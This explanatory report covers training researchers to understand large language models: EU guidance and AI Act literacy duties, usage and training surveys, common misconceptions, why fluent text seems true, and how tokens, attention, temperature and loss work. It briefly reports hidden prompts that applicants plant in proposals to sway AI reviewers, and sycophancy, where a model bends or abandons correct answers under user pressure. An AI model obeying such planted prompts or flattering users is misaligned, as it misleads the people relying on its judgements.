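# Training researchers to understand how large language models work: plausible text, truth and understanding

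## What researchers are being asked to understand

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and uses them to generate new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. Researchers in every discipline use these systems to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers. Universities, funders and governments increasingly want researchers to know these systems' limits, and usually rely on training, such as workshops, online courses or sessions in doctoral programmes.

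Any training on large language models has to teach researchers that a model produces text from learned probabilities, that fluent text may be false, and that it is still unsettled whether a model understands what it produces.

### The vocabulary

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It learns its probabilities in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *post-training*, the later stages, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to turn this text predictor into a model that replies to questions, and to shape how it answers.

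Most researchers now use language models connected to other software. *Retrieval* means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers, so the answer can draw on articles that were not in the training text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The model produces an instruction, a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

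Text is *plausible* when it is likely to occur given the preceding text and what the model learned, but plausible text isn't necessarily likely to be true. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement from a model, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. *Abstention* is declining to answer, or answering "I don't know". *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty should be correct.

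*Over-reliance* is a fault in the user, who accepts wrong output that they could have rejected. For example, a researcher has over-relied if they missed an error that they could have found by opening the cited article. Errors that the researcher had no way of finding do not count, which matters for course design because a lesson in checking would not have helped.

### Three claims of three kinds

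Trainers can easily run the three points together into one general warning. But they are different kinds of claim, and they need different support.

To say that a model produces text from learned probabilities is to describe a mechanism, as one might describe how a mass spectrometer sorts ions. Engineers wrote the procedure, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it and read the probabilities. How the network computes them internally is much harder to explain, but the description does not depend on that explanation.

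The second claim, which both argument and measurement can support, is that a sentence's fluency does not guarantee its truth. Researchers therefore need an *external check*, a test outside the generated text that could show it to be wrong. Current models are often right, and a trainer who suggests otherwise will lose credibility as soon as somebody tries one on a question from their own field. External checks are easy in some fields and difficult in others. The journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a mathematical proof, which can be checked against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test in a living system. When a computer accepts a proof, the guarantee comes from the checking program, and it would be just as good if a student had written the proof.

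Whether a model understands is disputed on philosophical and empirical grounds, and a course should present it that way. A trainer who says "of course, it doesn't really understand anything" in the same tone as the two earlier points has taken a side, perhaps without noticing. The warning about truth doesn't depend on that claim, since people who understand a subject still make false statements about it, and a pocket calculator gets sums right, though few people would say it understands them.

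### Who asks for the training

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third edition, May 2026) is the fullest official statement of what researchers should know. The guidelines come from the European Research Area Forum, a body of European countries and research organisations. They are not binding, but the Commission intends them for applicants to its research programmes, among others.

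Of researchers the Commission asks six things: to remain responsible for their output, to disclose substantial use of generative AI, to protect confidential and personal material, to obey the law, to keep learning how to use the tools, "including by undertaking training", and to refrain from substantial use in peer review and the evaluation of proposals. Under the first of these it expects them to know the tools' limitations, and it lists the most common:

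- Training data bias: skewed or inaccurate source material leads to skewed answers.
- Prompt bias: a model may fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or prefer, a tendency also known as sycophancy.
- Invented citations and incorrect summaries: a citation may be plausible and wrong, and where the cited paper does exist, the summary of it may still be wrong.
- Interpretability: a model is a "black box", in that it is hard to find out how it arrived at a particular response.

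In the previous edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025), the third item covered only invented citations. It now also covers unfaithful summaries, which gives researchers considerably more work. Anyone can check in about a minute whether an article exists, which would catch the fabricated references that have already reached published papers, but checking whether a summary is faithful requires reading the article.

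The Commission also defines hallucination more loosely than a course should, as false, nonsensical or inaccurate information from a generative system. Nonsense does little harm because readers notice it, so the errors worth a researcher's time are those that look right.

Research organisations should provide or facilitate training "for all career levels and disciplines", including for research managers and support staff. The European Commission emphasises verifying output, maintaining privacy, addressing bias, and protecting intellectual property and sensitive knowledge. Organisations should also track how their people use the tools, partly to identify training needs, and make it safe for researchers to disclose that use. Funders should promote and pay for training programmes, ask applicants to declare substantial use, and keep generative AI out of the assessment of scientific content. The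 new edition also warns funders about hidden prompts, which are instructions that applicants conceal in proposals to sway any AI system that processes them.

Of the three claims, the Commission's guidance clearly supports teaching only the one about truth. The Commission says little about mechanism beyond calling the tools "stochastic", meaning that the same input tends to give different output, and it doesn't explain why this happens. The black-box item is no obstacle to teaching the mechanism, because one can know the general procedure by which a model produces text without being able to say why it produced a particular sentence. The Commission takes no position on whether models understand. It rules out AI systems as authors because authorship implies agency and responsibility, but that rule is about responsibility for a paper and leaves open what a model comprehends. A course designer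 who wants to teach more than verification will have to justify it on other grounds, chiefly that people check better when they know where to expect errors, which still needs to be tested.

The law requires less than the guidelines recommend, but it is binding. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act creates a duty of "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how Article 4 changed. The article originally required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.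 It now requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that providers and deployers need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the recitals, the legislators explain that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The new wording has applied since 27 July 2026, the date of entry into force given in another law firm's briefing, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

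This duty seems to apply to universities. A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that the duty covers general-purpose chatbots, whatever the sector or the size of the organisation. The Act exempts systems that developers built and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory's own protein model might qualify for the exemption. A commercial chatbot under a campus licence is very unlikely to, because its maker built it for general use. The duty extends beyond staff to others who use AI on the organisation's behalf. This clearly includes contractors and, less clearly, doctoral students on stipends.

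The Act leaves the content of training almost entirely to employers. It requires no standard course or certificate. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations work out who uses which systems and for what, fit the measures to those people, keep records and evaluate the results. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, including large language models, then covering the particular systems in use, and then individual roles. This is sensible advice, but the law gives universities no standard for judging whether their researchers have learned anything.

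Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that the Innovation and Research Caucus has recommended ways for UK Research and Innovation, the United Kingdom's main public funder, to encourage the development of AI skills. So far this is advice to the funder, not a condition of its grants. Publishers also put pressure on researchers, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. Elsevier, for example, promotes AI literacy as an essential skill for researchers on the same page as its own AI workspace.

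### How much researchers use the tools, and who taught them

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined records of 15 million Gemini interactions with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the scientists use some form of AI every day. According to Hall's breakdown of the answers, only 7.2 per cent use it rarely or never. The scientists report that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average.

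Some of that time goes into checking the AI's output. Nearly nine in ten of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week. These figures are self-reported, and the scientists came from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be over-represented. The figures also don't measure how many errors the scientists caught.

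Logs of actual use give a different view. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for the output to be clarified, checked or revised. That share doesn't measure how often scientists check the output, because it includes requests such as asking for a shorter paragraph and misses checks made outside ChatGPT, such as opening the cited article in another window.

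Doctoral students are the obvious audience for training, and many have begun using AI to write their dissertations without waiting for it. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, looked for AI-generated writing in nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found it in 29 per cent of those filed in 2026 and in none filed before 2023, which suggests that their method rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI. The researchers could identify few universities with a policy that dealt explicitly with dissertation research.

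Figures on training are less reliable, but they all suggest that most researchers have had little formal training in AI. In April and May 2026, 322 people answered the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) from the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a US society of policy researchers. More than 80 per cent used general-purpose AI assistants. According to PolicyViz (2026), 80 per cent had taught themselves, 43 per cent had learned from colleagues, and 16 per cent had received training from their university or employer. Nearly two-thirds reported minimal or no formal training, and only one in five felt very confident that they could use AI effectively. The sample is small, comes from one field and includes only people who chose to reply to a newsletter or a post, so the exact percentages will not apply to researchers in other fields, such as chemists.

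Larger surveys ask researchers how they feel about their training, which is a weaker question. *Why AI literacy for researchers is the new essential skillset* (Evans, 2026) reports from Elsevier's own survey that 58 per cent of researchers had used AI for work, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and that 45 per cent felt undertrained. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the same two usage figures, presumably from the same survey, and adds that 27 per cent believed their training was adequate.

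One German survey also gave researchers a task. In June 2024 the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies invited all their employees to take part, and 6,215 researchers gave complete responses (190researchblog, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*). Respondents saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. The investigators ran each prompt ten times and counted it a success if at least one run gave the right answer or suggested uploading the picture. By this lenient standard, 21 per cent succeeded (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025), and those with training in prompting and AI did much better.

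That is encouraging, but people who sign up for a course may already have been better at this. The task also measured whether researchers could get a right answer from a model, but over-reliance depends on what they do with a wrong one.

### The decisions a course designer faces

There are five, and they are best taken in this order, since each depends on the one before.

1. What do participants believe now? Most of them are users already, and mostly self-taught. In the policy researchers' survey 80 per cent named accuracy, reliability or usefulness as a concern, so a lecture announcing that models make mistakes may be news to hardly anyone. What they think causes the mistakes is another matter, and the designer has to ask.
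2. What should the course explain? The mechanism can take ten minutes or a term. A reasonable limit is whatever helps a participant to predict where a model will go wrong, together with a fair account of the dispute over understanding.
3. What should participants practise? The European guidelines point to verification, and that includes the slow kind, reading a source to see whether the summary is faithful. Practice should use the participants' own tools and material from their own field, where they are able to recognise an error.
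4. How should the course test them? A participant can recite that fluent text may be false and then accept a false summary five minutes later. So the test has to put real output in front of people, and some of it has to be correct, or those who reject everything will get full marks.
5. How will anyone know whether it worked? A test at the end of the afternoon shows what people can do when they know that somebody is looking for mistakes. Whether they go on checking a month later, alone and with a deadline, takes a later measurement, and a comparison with similar researchers who have not yet had the course.

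## Finding out what researchers already believe

Most researchers come to a course on language models with their own explanation of how the tools work, based on using them. A trainer who doesn't know that explanation may spend an hour correcting beliefs that nobody in the room holds. Participants can also interpret a correct statement to fit a mistaken explanation. Somebody who thinks of a chatbot as a large database, for example, will agree that it produces false references and conclude that the database has some bad entries.

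### The usual wrong pictures

Some people think of a model as a database that stores facts and looks up answers, so they assume an error means a missing or faulty entry. They are less wary when they ask about well-known topics and famous authors, because they expect the database to cover those well. They also trust an answer more when it includes an exact figure or page number, because such details look like part of a record. But a model can generate a page number as easily as any other token. People keep thinking of models this way because models do get many facts right.

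The belief that chatbots are search engines is harder to correct because it is partly true. Many chatbots now use retrieval, and a trainer who denies that they search will be wrong about the software participants use. But the model still generates the sentence, which may claim more than the retrieved document supports. The typical mistake is to trust a working link without opening it. When the tool has not searched, the reference itself may be made up.

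Other users think the model knows the truth and sometimes hides it, so they question it as they would a witness. They ask "are you sure?" and assume the model is sincere if it repeats its answer, or was lying if it apologizes. Because of sycophancy, a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one when challenged. Researchers do study deception in models, but a model can invent a reference without intending to deceive.

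A program that picked words at random would not produce a grammatical sentence, let alone working code, but some researchers believe that language models work this way. The belief passes for healthy scepticism, and trainers sometimes encourage it. People who hold it may reject good output, or they may expect errors to look like gibberish and accept whatever reads well. Needless rejection does harm too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken. One excellent answer in a researcher's own field is also enough to make them abandon the belief, and they then have no way to explain the next error.

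### How students explain hallucination

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi for examples of hallucination, how they identified it, and whether they knew why it happens. The students answered these three open questions online in the autumn of 2025. One researcher coded the answers, the other reviewed each code, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed.

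Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about particular problems concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. These may not be the most frequent error, because, as Shoufan and Esmaeil point out, people can easily notice a non-existent article but may overlook a flaw in an argument.

The question about detection drew 96 usable comments. In more than half of them, the students relied on impressions, such as that the answer seemed illogical, too general, too long or unlike what they expected. The other 46 per cent mentioned verification, but 30 per cent of those described going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. About a third of all the comments therefore described an external check, such as consulting a textbook or running the code. Several students had remarked that the model can be convincing when it is wrong, so impressions are probably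 a poor way to detect wrong answers.

Shoufan and Esmaeil found four main explanations of why hallucination happens:

- The model searches a store of information and makes something up when it finds nothing.
- It predicts likely words from patterns in its training data.
- It does not understand what it produces, or cannot think.
- The user wrote a poor prompt.

Most of the students who answered pointed to the way models generate text, and many mentioned prediction or probability. Others described a database, despite several years of studying computer engineering. A user who blames the prompt may keep rewording the question until the answer looks right, which makes the answer more agreeable without testing it.

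Shoufan and Esmaeil treat the claim that models lack understanding as a sophisticated insight. That claim is disputed, so a trainer should ask participants who make it for their reasons. The percentages also need some care because they count comments, so students who made more comments count for more. The two researchers agreed on 87 to 93 per cent of codes, but the second coder could see the first coder's decisions, which makes agreement easier than if they had worked separately.

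These students probably know more about how language models work than the average historian or biologist, so the fact that some of them picture a model as a database suggests that trainers will meet the same belief among researchers. The students may be worse at checking output, because experienced researchers have had years of practice in following up references. The study also recorded what students said they do, and did not test whether they could detect an error. It is a good source of questions and categories for finding out what researchers believe, but its percentages do not apply to a research institute.

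### Why fluent text seems true

Trusting impressions is a reasonable habit, but language models have made it less reliable. Psychologists call text *fluent* when it is easy to process, and they have known for decades that this ease affects judgements of truth. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated the statements that appeared every time as increasingly likely to be true, whether they were true or false, while their ratings of new statements did not rise.

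Repetition makes a sentence easier to process, but it might also seem like confirmation from another source. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, removed that possibility by changing only the colour of the letters. People judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the letters stood out well against the background. Most participants had no way to check these short statements, so the experiments show what people rely on when they lack better evidence.

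Ease also affects how people judge their own learning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites work by Koriat and Bjork in which learners were strongly overconfident about material that felt easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that difficulty normally makes people stop and check, and that an instant, polished answer removes this signal, especially for novices. Clumsy prose about a technical subject is sometimes a sign that a human writer doesn't understand it well, but a language model's prose can be equally smooth whether or not the content is right.

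In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this misleads users. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For comparison, the researchers measured each model's confidence using its token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

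They looked for two gaps. The *calibration gap* is how much further people's confidence estimates lie from the model's real accuracy than the model's own probabilities do. The *discrimination gap* concerns the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

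The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. These people were also clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Participants who thought they knew a subject did no better at judging answers about it than those who thought they did not.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", too small a difference to favour either.

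People responded to expressed doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. However, the participants' own answers did not improve, because knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not tell them which answer was right.

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. With a current model that is nearly always right on such questions, users' high confidence would be close to the model's actual accuracy, and much of the calibration gap would disappear. The discrimination gap is less likely to close by itself, because a user who is equally confident about every answer still can't tell which answers are wrong, even if only one in fifty is.

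### Where expertise helps

The participants in that study mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so researchers may feel that the result does not apply to them. The experience of Sam Illingworth, a researcher who uses poetry to discuss environmental change, suggests where they are right. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise an article he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the article proved that poetry improves memory by 27 per cent.

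The article reports a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The study did not measure memory, and the figure of 27 per cent does not appear in the article. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth says he caught the error only because it was his own paper, since the summary was well written and the precise figure made it look checked.

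A colleague who knew the study might have wondered how a set of workshops could produce a percentage for memory. A climate scientist collecting evidence on public engagement would have had less reason to question the figure, and could have copied it into a grant proposal. Experts can notice a false sentence when it conflicts with what they expect. They have far fewer expectations just outside their own specialism, and researchers often ask for summaries of work they do not know.

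This is a single case, and Illingworth adds that the tools have improved since. He now rarely gets invented references. Most of the errors he sees are overclaims, where the source is real but the summary claims more than the source does. He thinks people check less for mistakes as mistakes become rarer. An overclaim is also less surprising than an invented finding, so even a specialist may need to check the original article to notice it.

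### Illusions of understanding

Researchers can also misjudge how well they understand a subject even when every sentence they have read about it is true. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools encourage scientists to believe they understand more than they do. They don't oppose all use of AI in science, but they think this problem would remain even with better models that hallucinate less.

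Their argument starts from the division of labour in science, which makes scientists rely on other people's knowledge and decide whom to trust. People tend to mistake knowledge they can access for their own. In one study that Messeri and Crockett cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said that they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who had answered test questions with AI assistance.

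Scientists have particular reasons to trust AI in this way, because they hope it will be faster and less biased than they are. Messeri and Crockett found such hopes at every stage of research, where AI might read the literature and propose hypotheses, stand in for human participants, analyse data too complex for people, or judge papers and proposals. They expect three illusions to result.

In an *illusion of explanatory depth*, people think they understand a phenomenon in more detail than they do. A researcher may, for example, mistake a model's accurate predictions of the phenomenon for an explanation of it. In an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. In an *illusion of objectivity*, people think a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects those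 of its developers and training data.

The evidence is strongest for the first of these, but even that comes largely from studies of the public and of internet searches. The other two are predictions about whole fields of science. Messeri and Crockett also accept that some of these illusions are older than AI.

*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* responds to an essay about how scientists overestimate their understanding in general. It argues that the essay mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. The same objection could be made about AI. No physicist understands every component of a large detector, but physics manages because somebody understands each one and colleagues test the results. On this view, a research community can function even if many of its members have illusions of understanding, provided that other members can expose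 those illusions.

Messeri and Crockett offer a possible answer with *scientific monocultures*, their term for fields in which one approach crowds out the rest. If most people in a field rely on the same few tools, the colleagues who should notice a blind spot will share it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that no individual holds scientific understanding alone, but warns that a community can accumulate knowledge while losing its ability to understand or challenge it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether enough people in a field can still check its results, which may differ between, say, number theory and clinical epidemiology.

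*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives a more hopeful view of what the tools can add. It describes three ways AI could contribute to scientific understanding. In two of them, people gain the understanding with a machine's help. In the third, the machine itself understands, which assumes that machines can understand, though this is disputed.

A trainer can use part of Messeri and Crockett's argument without settling the rest. They consider the risk lower for tasks within a researcher's own expertise, such as producing code that the researcher could have written given enough time. Participants can check whether their own uses of a model fit that description. Someone who asks a model for a statistical analysis that they could not have done, and could not explain to a colleague, has reason to be careful even if the analysis is correct.

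### Why self-ratings are a poor guide

Asking participants how well they understand AI would be quicker, but it would measure their confidence, which several studies have found to be a poor predictor of performance.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI had averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

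The participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores a little more, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. Claimed understanding was practically unrelated to how many problems participants solved.

In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 participants extra money for estimating their own scores accurately. People with ChatGPT solved an average of 13.3 problems but thought they had solved 17.1. People without it solved 9.7 but thought they had solved 13.6. ChatGPT therefore raised scores, but both groups overestimated theirs by nearly four problems. This fits the study's title, though some accounts of the study suggest that ChatGPT had a larger effect on self-assessment.

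In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, study co-author Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the study cannot show that people who know more about AI judge themselves less accurately, because participants rated their own AI literacy, and people who rate themselves generously on one question may well do so on others.

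A trainer would also be wrong to tell a class that AI users are always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, people on average underestimated their scores on a final test marked out of six. Those who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.9 points and those who had used it without further support by 0.5, but the differences between the experiment's groups were not statistically significant.

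*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) matters more for choosing what to teach, because it found that students' self-reported scores on generative AI did not predict how they managed their use of a model during a science task or how well they did on it. Even reports of simple habits can be quite inaccurate. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected to use AI for 33 per cent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. For the easy versions, they expected 20 per cent and the actual rate was 38 per cent.

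### A ten-minute diagnostic

Open questions about particular events avoid much of this trouble. The six below adapt and extend those of Shoufan and Esmaeil. They leave out the word "hallucination" because some participants will not know it and others will respond with a memorised definition. Participants should answer before any teaching, on paper and without their devices, because Shoufan and Esmaeil could not rule out that some of their students had consulted a chatbot. Answers should be anonymous, since participants may describe AI use they have never disclosed. The exercise takes ten minutes, with a minute and a half for each question and a minute to hand out and collect the sheets.

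1. *Describe the last time an AI tool gave you something wrong in your work. How did you find out?* The answer shows which errors a participant is able to notice, and whether they found this one by impression, by asking the model again or by an external check. "It has never happened" may mean that they rarely use the tools, or that they rarely check.
2. *A chatbot gives you an author, title, journal and year. Where did those details come from?* "From its database" and "from the internet" reveal the two look-up pictures. A good answer depends on whether the tool searched, and mentions that the model may have generated the details itself.
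3. *Why does such a tool sometimes give a wrong answer in a confident tone?* Participants may blame gaps in the data, a bad prompt, dishonesty or chance. Those who mention learned probabilities have the beginnings of the mechanism, though they may have only the phrase, so their answer to the first question is worth reading beside this one.
4. *You ask "are you sure?" and the tool changes its answer. What have you learned?* People who picture a witness under questioning will say that it has admitted a mistake. A better answer is that the new version needs checking as much as the old one did.
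5. *You have two AI summaries, one of a paper in your specialism and one from a field you don't know. What would you do before using each?* This shows whether participants know where their expertise stops. Some will check the familiar paper more closely, because they know how to, and take the unfamiliar one on trust.
6. *Does a language model understand what it writes? What would change your mind?* Neither yes nor no is a wrong answer. The second half separates people who have reasons from those who regard the matter as closed, and it often brings out what they mean by "understand".

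Two people should sort the answers separately before they compare notes. They should allow for participants who hold several pictures of how a model works, since one person may well describe probabilities in one answer and a database in the next. The results should be used to guide teaching, not to grade participants.

Finding out what researchers already believe can change the plan for the day considerably. If most of the group describe the model as a database, the course needs time on how a model produces text. If they explain the mechanism correctly but found their last error because it "looked odd", they need only a short reminder of the mechanism, and the time is better spent opening sources.

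## Explaining how a language model produces text

A participant who thinks of a chatbot as a database will keep thinking of it that way until a trainer offers a better explanation. The trainer can use one short prompt, "The capital of Australia is", to explain the whole process, from the words a user types to the word that appears on the screen. The mathematics needs only exponentials and logarithms, and the trainer can leave out the formulas for groups that don't want them.

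### From the prompt to a list of scores

Software first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS*, a tutorial by Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali for researchers who mainly use linear regression, gives vocabulary sizes of 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 (2019) and about 200,000 for GPT-4o. Developers build the vocabulary with an algorithm that repeatedly merges character sequences that often occur together. Common English words therefore usually get their own token, while rare words and words in other languages break into pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

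Some odd mistakes come from tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the model receives the word as a few token numbers, not as letters.

The model then looks up a *vector* for each token, which is a long list of numbers set during training. GPT-3 used 12,288 numbers per token. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the vector for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "democracy". The model also needs information about word order. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

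At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in a sentence about money. *Attention* is the operation that brings in the surrounding words. From each token's vector the model computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are three further vectors. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a closer match gives a larger weight. It adds up the values in proportion to these weights and uses the sum to adjust the token's vector. In matrix form:

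Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from search engines, but a query here is a row of numbers rather than a question. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one.

In the example, a good model will give "capital" and "Australia" a lot of weight when it updates the vector for "is", because those two words largely determine what can follow. The model runs several such comparisons in parallel, passes each vector through a small network, and repeats the whole block many times (GPT-3 has 96 blocks). Most audiences only need to know that the vector at the last position comes to reflect the whole prompt. The model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is called the *context window*, and text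 outside the window has no effect on the answer.

Finally, the model compares the last vector with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a *score*, called a logit. GPT-4o computes about 200,000 scores to produce one token.

### From scores to a word

Suppose that only three tokens could follow the prompt and that the model gave Canberra a score of 4, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is the real one. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities, and a setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly it favours high scores:

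P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by the total gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Bilinski and colleagues point out that anyone who has fitted a multinomial logistic regression has used this function.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
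| Canberra | 4 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it would produce a wrong city about three times in ten. This draw is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers, which is what the European guidelines mean by calling the tools stochastic. Developers often exclude the least probable tokens from the draw. Each is rare, but a vocabulary contains so many that together they would appear often enough to spoil the text.

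The program can also skip the draw and always take the token with the highest score. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this greedy decoding in *Large Language Models*, an earlier draft chapter of their textbook. It always gives the same text for the same model and input. The output of commercial services can still vary a little at this setting, because rounding depends on how the hardware groups its calculations.

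A language model can give the same wrong answer every time, just as a laboratory balance can consistently read three grams too heavy. Researchers value repeatable results, and some will mistake a repeatable answer for a reliable one. If Sydney's and Canberra's scores were swapped, so that Sydney had 4 and Canberra 3, greedy decoding would always give "Sydney". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of that wrong answer from 0.71 to 0.88. Temperature divides every score by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so no temperature can make a true answer more probable than a false one with a higher score.

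Some newer models have no temperature setting. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, whose users instead choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning.

Once the program has a token, it adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44, and after "all" it is "the" with a probability of 0.77. The probability of "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The *chain rule* extends this multiplication to a text of any length, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

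P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program adds each token it draws to the input for the next one. If it draws "Sydney", the model then continues a text in which Sydney is the capital, and a sentence about the parliament buildings in Sydney becomes more probable.

### Where the scores come from

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that turn a prompt into scores. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training starts from random parameters. At every position in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program checks how much probability the token that really comes next received. The measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over N positions:

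Loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(actual next token | all preceding tokens)

With the probabilities from the example and natural logarithms, the loss at one position is 0.35 if the next word is "Canberra", 1.35 if it is "Sydney" and 3.35 if it is "Melbourne". The training program then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If "Canberra" came next, the program pushes the score for "Canberra" up with a strength of 0.295, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and pushes the scores for the other two down with strengths of 0.260 and 0.035. Trillions of such adjustments produce the final model.

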